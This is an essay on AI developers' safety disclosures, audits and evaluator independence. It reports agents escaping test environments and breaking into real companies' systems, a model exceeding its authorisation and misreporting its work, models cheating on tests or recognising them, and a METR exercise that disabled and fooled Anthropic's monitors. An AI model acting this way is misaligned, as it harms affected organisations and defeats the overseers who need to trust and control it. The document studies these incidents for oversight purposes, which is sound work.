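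Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If it wanted to burden small competitors, we would expect it to favour strict rules that apply to everyone. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic worked against tough enforcement, independent agencies and protections for whistleblowers. It also accuses Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of falsely claiming that New York's RAISE bill would harm small companies. Amodei disputes the broader claim that Anthropic opposes strong rules. If the allegations are true, they suggest that Anthropic was trying to limit its own burdens more than to keep competitors out.

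In comments to the Associated Press, Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, criticized companies for drawing up their own auditing standards instead of asking the center for more oversight. A developer that writes the rules can benefit even without keeping competitors out, because it can choose standards it already meets.

### What warnings and restraint cost

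An expensive action is usually better evidence of sincerity than a warning. The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s that an action can reveal what someone privately believes if faking it would be too expensive. Suppose that restricting a model would cost a developer $2 billion in sales and bring it publicity worth $500 million. If the developer thinks the model is harmless, it will lose $1.5 billion by restricting it anyway. If it expects a full release to cause damage that would cost it $3 billion, it will save money by restricting the model.

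Restricting a model signals real concern about its risks when the developer loses more in sales than it gains from the publicity. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-2 was a weak signal by this standard, because the company had no commercial product and so lost no sales.

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos were a stronger signal. The company told investors that limiting the release might have cost it revenue in the short term. But the restrictions also brought enormous publicity and gave selected organisations early access, and if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone, it would have lost less revenue by limiting the release. It probably gave up real money, but it apparently published no figure, so the amount is unknown.

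Pauses after an accident are harder to interpret. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, according to The Signal, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. In September, after an agent escaped a test environment and reached the internet, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training that agent's model. Both companies would have faced much worse criticism if they had continued and caused another breach. The pauses delayed their work, but the companies may have been protecting their reputations as much as acting for safety.

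Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more, since it had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Inc. Russia reports that the model misled users more often than its predecessor in internal tests. But many customers would reject an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. OpenAI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests it lost some months of sales rather than the whole product line.

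Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety concerns. But the company continued to raise money privately. The Paypers reports that in October it was moving quickly to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic's listing, and telling them that growth had accelerated. Postponing a share offering is a much weaker sign of caution when a company can get the money elsewhere.

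Developers can also face political retaliation for their safety positions. Anthropic says in its prospectus that influential politicians have criticised its views and may continue to do so. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company fears selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, President Trump had attacked Amodei in September and has called AI's potential harms a "hoax". A company that cared only about pleasing this government would have said less about catastrophe.

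Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has had the clearest cost. Amodei refused to give the military unlimited rights to use Claude for autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. The administration then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred Pentagon contractors from using Claude (edgyoptimist, *AI, at a Crossroads*). Anthropic is still fighting the label in court and has told investors that the dispute could damage its reputation whatever the result. Its refusal is good evidence that it will sometimes give up money for a principle. But the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic reports the risk of catastrophe accurately.

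## What developers publish, leave out and delay

A developer that wants to look safe can leave bad results out of its system card without writing anything false. Economic theory suggests that this shouldn't work, because readers will assume the worst about a company that stays silent.

### Why silence should be self-defeating

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) made this argument about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. Suppose three AI developers have each run the same safety test. If customers knew the results, they would pay $90 for a licence to the safest model, $60 for the middle one and $30 for the least safe. If all three developers hide their results, customers can't tell the models apart and offer the average, $60.

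The safest developer can get $90 by publishing. Customers then know that a silent developer has either the $60 model or the $30 model, so they offer $45. The middle developer can get $60 by publishing, so it has a reason to publish too. Only the least safe developer is left, and customers offer it $30, the same as if it had published.

The argument assumes that customers know that every developer has results, that publishing costs nothing, and that all customers draw the right inference. If any of these is false, a developer with bad results can gain by hiding them.

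| What changes | Who publishes | Average offer to a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The top two | $30 |
| Publishing costs $20 | Only the safest | $45 |
| Half of all developers never ran the test | The top two, if they have results | $52.50 |
| Half of all customers assume that a silent developer is average | The top two | $45 |

In the second row, the middle developer would keep only $40 after paying to publish, so it stays silent and takes $45.

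The third row follows Dye (1985), who pointed out that a silent seller may have no evidence. Suppose there are six developers, two at each quality level, and one of each pair has run the test. The two with good results publish. The four silent developers are the three that never tested, whose models are worth $60 on average, and the one that knows its model is worth $30. Customers can't tell these four apart, so they offer each $52.50. The developer with the bad result gains $22.50, while those that never tested lose $7.50 each.

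Customers may also fail to treat missing information as a bad sign. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) that films that studios withheld from critics before release earned more in American cinemas than other films of similar quality. Audiences apparently didn't see the lack of reviews as a warning.

All three assumptions are doubtful for AI developers. Outsiders rarely know which tests a company has run, publishing detailed results can help competitors or attackers, and most customers never read a system card.

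Readers can learn more from a developer's silence when the developer has promised to publish. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that it publishes a card or an addendum with each new family of models, so readers would notice if one never appeared. They are much less likely to notice a test missing from a card unless they know which tests to expect.

### How much companies disclose

Researchers can expose gaps in disclosure by listing what companies should publish and checking each item. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how companies build, test and distribute their main models. The researchers asked 23 companies for reports, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled public information themselves. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and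 agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then dispute the scores.

The 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle group.

Companies disclosed much more about what their models could do than about the dangers they posed. Twelve published capability tests, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only three reported how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help sell a model, while risk results might help someone sue the company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also found that developers of the most advanced models rarely publish results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

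The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but the two years' scores are not directly comparable because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, made many of the others stricter, and scored some companies for the first time. The drop in participation is a better sign of declining openness. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for computing, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

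*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed evaluations of social impacts, including bias, privacy and carbon emissions. It covered 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result. Companies' release reports averaged 0.56, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

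The study's method probably explains part of this gap. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic, so those studies covered it, whereas a company's report scored zero on every topic it skipped. The study also excluded tests for dangers such as biological weapons, so it offers little evidence on how developers report catastrophic risk.

Its evidence on trends is more useful. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, though the earlier figure covers only four models. Companies had published these numbers before, so the decline is hard to explain by a lack of ways to measure them. In one of ten anonymous interviews, a person at a for-profit developer said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said of bias that "it's something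 we downplay", citing the political climate. Both describe deliberate omission, though these are only two people's accounts.

### Promises to the White House

Companies may also fail to show that they kept their promises. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company on the evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%.

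Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero only means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to protect the weights but not to publish how they did it, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it didn't publish details.

The companies had also promised to encourage people to report flaws, and eight scored zero on this commitment. Silence about rewards for reporting is harder to excuse, because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it. A company that has one should want to advertise it, so it is more reasonable here to infer that a silent company has none.

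Some scores depended on interpretation. The commitments included vague phrases such as "empowering trust and safety teams", and the two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of their decisions. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, and that companies publish a progress report after, for example, six months.

### What is missing from the cards

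Indices count missing disclosures but don't show how each one affects a reader. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's best results because they would need the company's internal tools, private methods or a very large computing budget. The other companies' cards had similar problems.

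Simula mainly criticised Anthropic for putting two setbacks beneath a reassuring headline in its card. One was the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The other was that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking malicious instructions hidden in other text. Anthropic disclosed both results, but someone who read only the summary would have come away with too favourable an impression. Simula found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

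Developers can also publish a card too late to help people decide whether to use a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said the first version was experimental, but people were already using it and needed the information just as much. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. That is a sensible reason if the model adds no new risk, but readers would normally look in the card for evidence of that.

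Developers sometimes stop reporting a test when they release a new version. Meta published detailed bias results for its OPT, LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 models, but Reuel and colleagues found only vague mentions in its most recent release. Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training. A developer may have a good reason to drop a test. One person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues, for example, said that no adequate bias tests existed. The developer could explain such a reason in one sentence. If it doesn't, only someone who compares the old and new cards will notice the change.

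A published number can mislead readers when the developer leaves out the baseline. Anthropic, for example, did not say how many of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed had an open internet connection. If only 600 did, its models broke into real systems in 1% of them. Simula's sevenfold increase also lacks a baseline, so it could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

Redaction is easier for readers to judge because they can see that something is missing. When Anthropic redacted an appendix of its February risk report, readers knew that the appendix existed or, in Dye's terms, that the seller had evidence. They couldn't tell whether the hidden text would weaken the conclusion, but an outside reviewer with the full report could tell them without revealing the text.

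### When the reasons for withholding hold

Security is the best reason to withhold information. A developer shouldn't publish the prompts that got a model to explain how to make a weapon, or the exact settings of a filter that attackers want to bypass. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold a general description of safeguards. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index described their measures against theft of model weights in enough detail to earn the index's point for that disclosure. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

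Wan and colleagues report that some companies published security information for the first time because it was requested for the index. The companies had evidently been able to disclose it all along, and may have held back out of caution or because nobody thought it worth the effort.

Competition plausibly explains secrecy about computing and training methods, which rivals could copy. IBM disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for data processing, so such disclosures are possible. But competitors would learn more from similar disclosures by OpenAI or Anthropic. Competition explains little about missing safety results, because a rival gains no obvious technical advantage from learning how often a model gives harmful answers.

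Companies also have legal reasons to withhold information. Copyright owners have sued several developers over their training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case. A lawyer might therefore advise against publishing a list of data sources. The lawyer might also advise against publishing a frightening test result, even though users need that information. Reuel and colleagues suggest protecting companies that report in good faith, which would make disclosure less risky for them.

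Some companies gave the index team less convincing explanations. One said it was too busy to prepare a report, which is more believable from a small developer than from one of the world's richest companies. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three companies with the highest scores all sell mainly to businesses.

A developer can also be justified in publishing no result, at least for a while, when no reliable test exists. Reuel and colleagues found that few good methods exist for assessing privacy or the treatment of data workers. A developer that has no result for this reason can say so, and readers who believe it would then know that it isn't hiding a bad one.

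### One faulty test setup, four disclosures

Developers also decide how soon to publish bad news. In the summer of 2026, four developers learned of similar incidents within about a week, so their delays are easy to compare. Irregular, whose misconfigured test environments had let Anthropic's models reach the internet, also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular considered the breaches at all four companies one issue.

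| Developer | What its models entered | Developer learned | Those affected learned | Public learned | First to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, from April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | A real website | 29 July | During Irregular's investigation | By 5 August | OpenAI |
| Meta | One company's system | Late July | During Irregular's investigation | August | Meta |
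| Google | Three companies, in May | Late July | During Irregular's investigation | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |

In a post that Willison (2026) linked to on 5 August, OpenAI described its case and an incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Meta's case was similar. According to The Insider's *Gemini во время тестов взломал три компании*, Meta said in August that its model had reached the internet through an error in Irregular's test environment and entered an outside company's system.

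Google waited much longer. In its May test, Gemini was supposed to get information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. According to the Journal's account, reported in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Gemini tried passwords in one run until it got into a real company's system. In two others, it used login details from public repositories to enter other companies' systems. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the target as real.

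Irregular told Google about this at the end of July, but Google said nothing publicly until the Journal contacted it in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. By then Google had notified the three companies and the federal authorities. Google said it hadn't considered public disclosure necessary because the model had done no harm and had stopped by itself. It compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which security researchers find flaws and report them to the affected organisation.

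The comparison with bug bounties is weak because companies that run them invite researchers to look for flaws, and none of the three companies had invited Gemini. Google's point that the model stopped is stronger. If Google's account is accurate, Gemini behaved more safely than Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and continued. But whether or not the model stopped, the incidents showed that a test environment Google relied on was not isolated.

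Companies can have good reason to delay disclosure until they have repaired a flaw and warned the people affected. That reason no longer applied by the time Google spoke. In Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Irregular said it had resolved all known issues on its side "weeks ago".

Google's silence is also the opposite of what Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts, which is that the developer whose model behaved best will publish first so that people don't confuse it with the others. Google considered its story reassuring but was the last to tell it. It may have expected headlines about hacking whatever the details, or thought few people would notice its silence.

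Until September, readers could not tell what that silence meant. *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected other developers. Google already knew that it had, but outsiders could not distinguish Google from a company with nothing to report, as in Dye's example.

A delay before a developer discovers an incident means something different from a delay in disclosing it afterwards. Anthropic's three-month delay was a failure of monitoring, while Google chose to stay silent for seven weeks after Irregular warned it. OpenAI's delay was longer. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* noted in September that OpenAI had only recently revealed that its agents hacked RubyGems, a service for distributing software, in May. How much that delay counts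 against OpenAI depends on when it found out about the hack.

Disclosing failures promptly can help other companies find their own. OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack led to Anthropic's search, and Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI of its case two days later, which suggests that Anthropic's search prompted Irregular to check its work for other clients. If OpenAI had not disclosed the attack, all four developers might have gone on using the faulty environments.

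Google confirmed the incidents but did not identify the Gemini model responsible, saying only that it was not the newest. A business that uses an older Gemini model therefore can't tell whether its model is the one that got into someone else's system by guessing.

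## Independent evaluation and who pays for it

A business that can't find out which Gemini model broke into other companies' systems could rely on an outsider who has seen Google's records. But an outsider corrects a developer's bias only if she doesn't share it, and people who test AI models for a living often depend on the developer for access, permission or money.

### What an evaluator needs

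Evaluators need access to developers' evidence, most of which is private. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case couldn't always tell whether an analysis was missing or just unpublished. Evaluators also need time. The three researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, and each would have had to read almost 4,000 messages and files a day to get through them all.

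An independent evaluator needs to be free to choose her questions. OpenAI limited one investigation to events from 26 June onwards, which excluded the warning signs in May. She also needs to be free to publish her findings. Irregular knew in August that its faulty test environments had affected Google, but wouldn't say so to reporters. Finally, her income shouldn't depend on what she finds. A testing company that alarms its client may not get the next contract, and it has only a handful of possible clients.

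None of the main groups of evaluators has all five.

| Evaluator | Access | Time | Choice of questions | Freedom to publish | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted testers, such as Irregular | What the contract allows | Often the weeks before a release | Mostly the client's | Usually needs the client's consent | The developer pays |
| METR | Unredacted reports, private answers, sometimes internal systems | Days to months | Its own, within an agreed scope | Developers can redact, and Anthropic could veto whole reviews | Donations |
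| UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased models, by agreement | Often the weeks before a release | Its own, within government priorities | Publishes some results and gives others to the developer | Taxpayers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Unreleased models, by agreement | Often the weeks before a release | Mostly national security | The government decides | Taxpayers |
| Uninvited researchers | Only what any customer can use | Unlimited, but only after release | Entirely their own | Free, at some legal risk | Universities, grants or their own savings |

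The two government bodies don't need money from developers, but they have needed their consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the American center in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Governments can also favor certain results. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 and gave it the job of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, which fits awkwardly with exposing those companies' failures.

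The British institute has produced unwelcome results, including its finding about Mythos 5 and safety research. But Anthropic published that finding in its own system card, under a reassuring headline. When an evaluator leaves publication to the developer, the developer also chooses what to emphasize.

### Testing without permission

Uninvited researchers are the most independent of these evaluators but have the least access. They can try to jailbreak a public model, but they can't examine one that a company uses only internally. They also risk losing their accounts or being sued under anti-hacking laws, because developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards.

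*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written for the state's governor, recommended similar protection. The main argument for this protection is that fear distorts what the public learns. A researcher who needs her account for next year's work has a reason to withhold a result that would embarrass the company, even if the company never threatens her.

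One objection to protecting testers from legal action is that criminals could claim to be researchers, or that a careless test could hurt other people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes protecting only testers who follow established good practice, and keeping someone liable for any harm. Computer security offers a partial precedent. Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, so AI researchers would also need developers to promise not to sue them.

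### Four levels of assurance

An invited auditor can see much more, but readers need to know how much she saw and how much she accepted without verifying. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. The paper calls this the peak of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for developers of frontier models. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't possible yet because the methods don't exist.

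It matters whether an auditor examines the whole company. Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractor platforms for almost a year. An auditor who tested only the filters might have found that they worked well. She would have discovered the gap only by asking where people could use Claude without them.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. To protect auditors' independence, they recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit work and the industry. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

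Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI models or companies, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations might get more work or influence if audits became standard. But the authors also recommend rules that would constrain auditors, and call for urgent work on ways to pay them that reduce their dependence on the companies they examine.

### The Gujarat experiment

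The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the regulator to change this for 233 randomly chosen plants out of 473. The rest kept the old system.

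The experiment ran for two years and changed several things at once:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
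4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limits. They said 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while back-checks put the figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

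The plants' emissions then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The regulator could punish a plant for a bad reading, so an honest audit gave the plant a reason to clean up.

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not which part mattered most. This makes the result harder to apply to AI, where some parts would be much easier to copy than others. Random assignment would be hard to copy because it requires many auditors with similar skills, and few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Central payment would be easier, since a levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would raise about $68 million a year.

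Back-checks may be the easiest part to copy. Someone could pick a few results at random from each system card and have another organisation repeat them. Epoch AI did something similar with scores on science questions and found little exaggeration. But a back-check needs something definite to measure, such as the emissions from a chimney. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a model meets Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which is the ability to replace rare talent in weapons research.

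### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. They once sold their ratings to investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

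By the 2000s, credit rating agencies were earning large fees for rating securities built from home loans. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that had received it that year. The fees don't explain all of this, because the agencies also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, a mistake many investors shared.

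An issuer could also get opinions from several agencies and pay for the most favourable one. This distorts ratings even if every agency is honest. The hypothetical checker from the discussion of funding passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, so a pass raises a reader's confidence from 80% to 97%. If a developer can hire three such checkers and publish any pass it gets, an unsafe model will get at least one pass 27% of the time, assuming the checkers' errors are independent. A published pass then raises the reader's confidence only to 94%.

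Contracted AI testing shares several features with credit ratings. The developer chooses the tester, pays for the work and can usually decide what to publish, and a tester that loses one client loses a large share of its market. But AI testing has no equivalent of the rules that allowed many banks and pension funds to hold only highly rated bonds, which meant issuers needed a good rating more than an accurate one. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems. That would create more work for auditors, but it would also give developers a stronger reason to look for an auditor who will pass them.

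### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR has published detailed reviews of three Anthropic risk assessments. They are the fullest public record of an outsider checking a developer's argument.

| Published | Subject | METR's view of the rating | Its main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was very low | The models might hide bad aims without mentioning them in their written reasoning |
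| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | The model may have recognised Anthropic's tests |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but relied on other evidence | Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees |

For the first review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal critique and samples of its test data. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, then sought interviews with employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It completed only one interview before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

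The list exposed an error in Anthropic's account of its training. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but a model penalized in training for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This looks more like overconfidence than deception, because Anthropic found the problem itself after METR asked.

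In the second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also assessed five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. Anthropic said it withheld four to protect intellectual property and the fifth for public safety. METR read all five and concluded that publishing them would have disadvantaged Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought some information from one passage could safely be released.

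METR disagreed most strongly with Anthropic about whether the company would have noticed if Opus 4.6 had hidden, dangerous aims. Anthropic considered the model very unlikely to be capable of hiding them. METR was uncertain, partly because it expected the model to recognise artificial test scenarios. It had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't searched for cheating in exactly the same way for both models. If Anthropic's tests had missed this kind of cheating, they might also have missed more serious behaviour.

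Not every error favoured Anthropic. The company privately told METR that its SHADE-Arena sabotage tests had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of hidden sabotage than the published result suggested. As a result, METR worried slightly less about the model but slightly more about undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic's employee survey is the clearest example of a bias that an outsider could spot. It asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three first said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic went back to those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of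 the five had never directly said that the model fell short.

Anthropic followed up only with the five of 16 employees whose answers were alarming, so if any of the other 11 had misread the question, nobody corrected them. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, since the most important table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 employees had chosen it from the start, Anthropic couldn't have concluded from this that the risk was "very low".

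METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests and months of public use gave no sign that the model could automate a whole field of research.

Anthropic changed its documents in response to these reviews. During the first one, METR cut its list of significant problems from six to three and its list of minor ones from 17 to nine. After Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR dropped another two significant problems and six minor ones. The changes improved the arguments and the descriptions of the evidence, but the risk ratings stayed the same.

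METR may have left Anthropic's ratings unchanged because they were right from the start, or because it was reluctant to reject the conclusion of a company whose cooperation it needed. METR was willing to call the evidence inadequate, which counts against the second explanation, though criticising an argument is less damaging to a company than disputing its conclusion.

The confidentiality agreement also let Anthropic block publication of either of the 2026 reviews. It blocked neither, although METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the reviews were under way, so readers would have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact sensitive details but not block a whole review.

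The scope of the reviews was a more serious limit. METR didn't examine the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, one of which contained the rating that Anthropic later had to raise. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review for the August report but hadn't.

METR has since tried a design that is harder for any one company to influence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Because one evaluator examined all four companies, the results are easier to compare than four self-assessments. METR also stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

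### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can notice things nobody thought to write down. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work within the company. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reported that Altman and Elon Musk agreed with his call. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Altman promised OpenAI would let evaluators in too.

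There is little public evidence that either company has carried out its pledge. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as repeating the commitment, but that doesn't show that work has started. To judge the pledges, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, which systems they can access, who pays them, and whether they can publish without permission.

The best example of such work came before the pledges, when a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring system. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and monitors able to read those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore concluded that current models would find such an attack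 very hard.

That conclusion assumes that a model must write its plans where a monitor can read them. METR itself had questioned a similar assumption in its reviews of the sabotage reports. The exercise still led Anthropic to fix some of the weaknesses, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post adds that Anthropic described other gaps in its monitoring only in the unredacted version of its August report, to keep the details out of search engines and future models' training data.

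Working inside a company can also make an evaluator less independent. American bank supervisors have long placed examiners inside the largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had examiners at Wells Fargo while the bank's employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. These examiners had access and time, and the bank didn't employ them. But in 2017, the agency's own review found that its staff had known of about 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 and had failed to follow them up properly.

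The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in late September that AI companies had also discussed auditing one another. A rival has the right skills and no reason to flatter, but it benefits from a harsh verdict. Two companies that expect to audit each other every year might also tacitly agree to be lenient. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, includes an external auditor. Like the September pledges, the accord leaves much to the discretion of whoever chooses and pays the auditor.

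### Who funds the safety groups

METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. Donations fund its work, so its independence depends partly on where its donors' money comes from. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, in the Center for AI Safety's November newsletter, claimed that Anthropic's leadership built most of the organisations in the AI safety field and is "roughly its sole funder". It argued that researchers avoid criticising Anthropic because they fear losing grants or jobs.

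For most of the field's history, grant records don't support the claim of a sole funder. They show several donors, none of whom runs Anthropic. The largest was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supported many other groups. The Future of Life Institute received its largest gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

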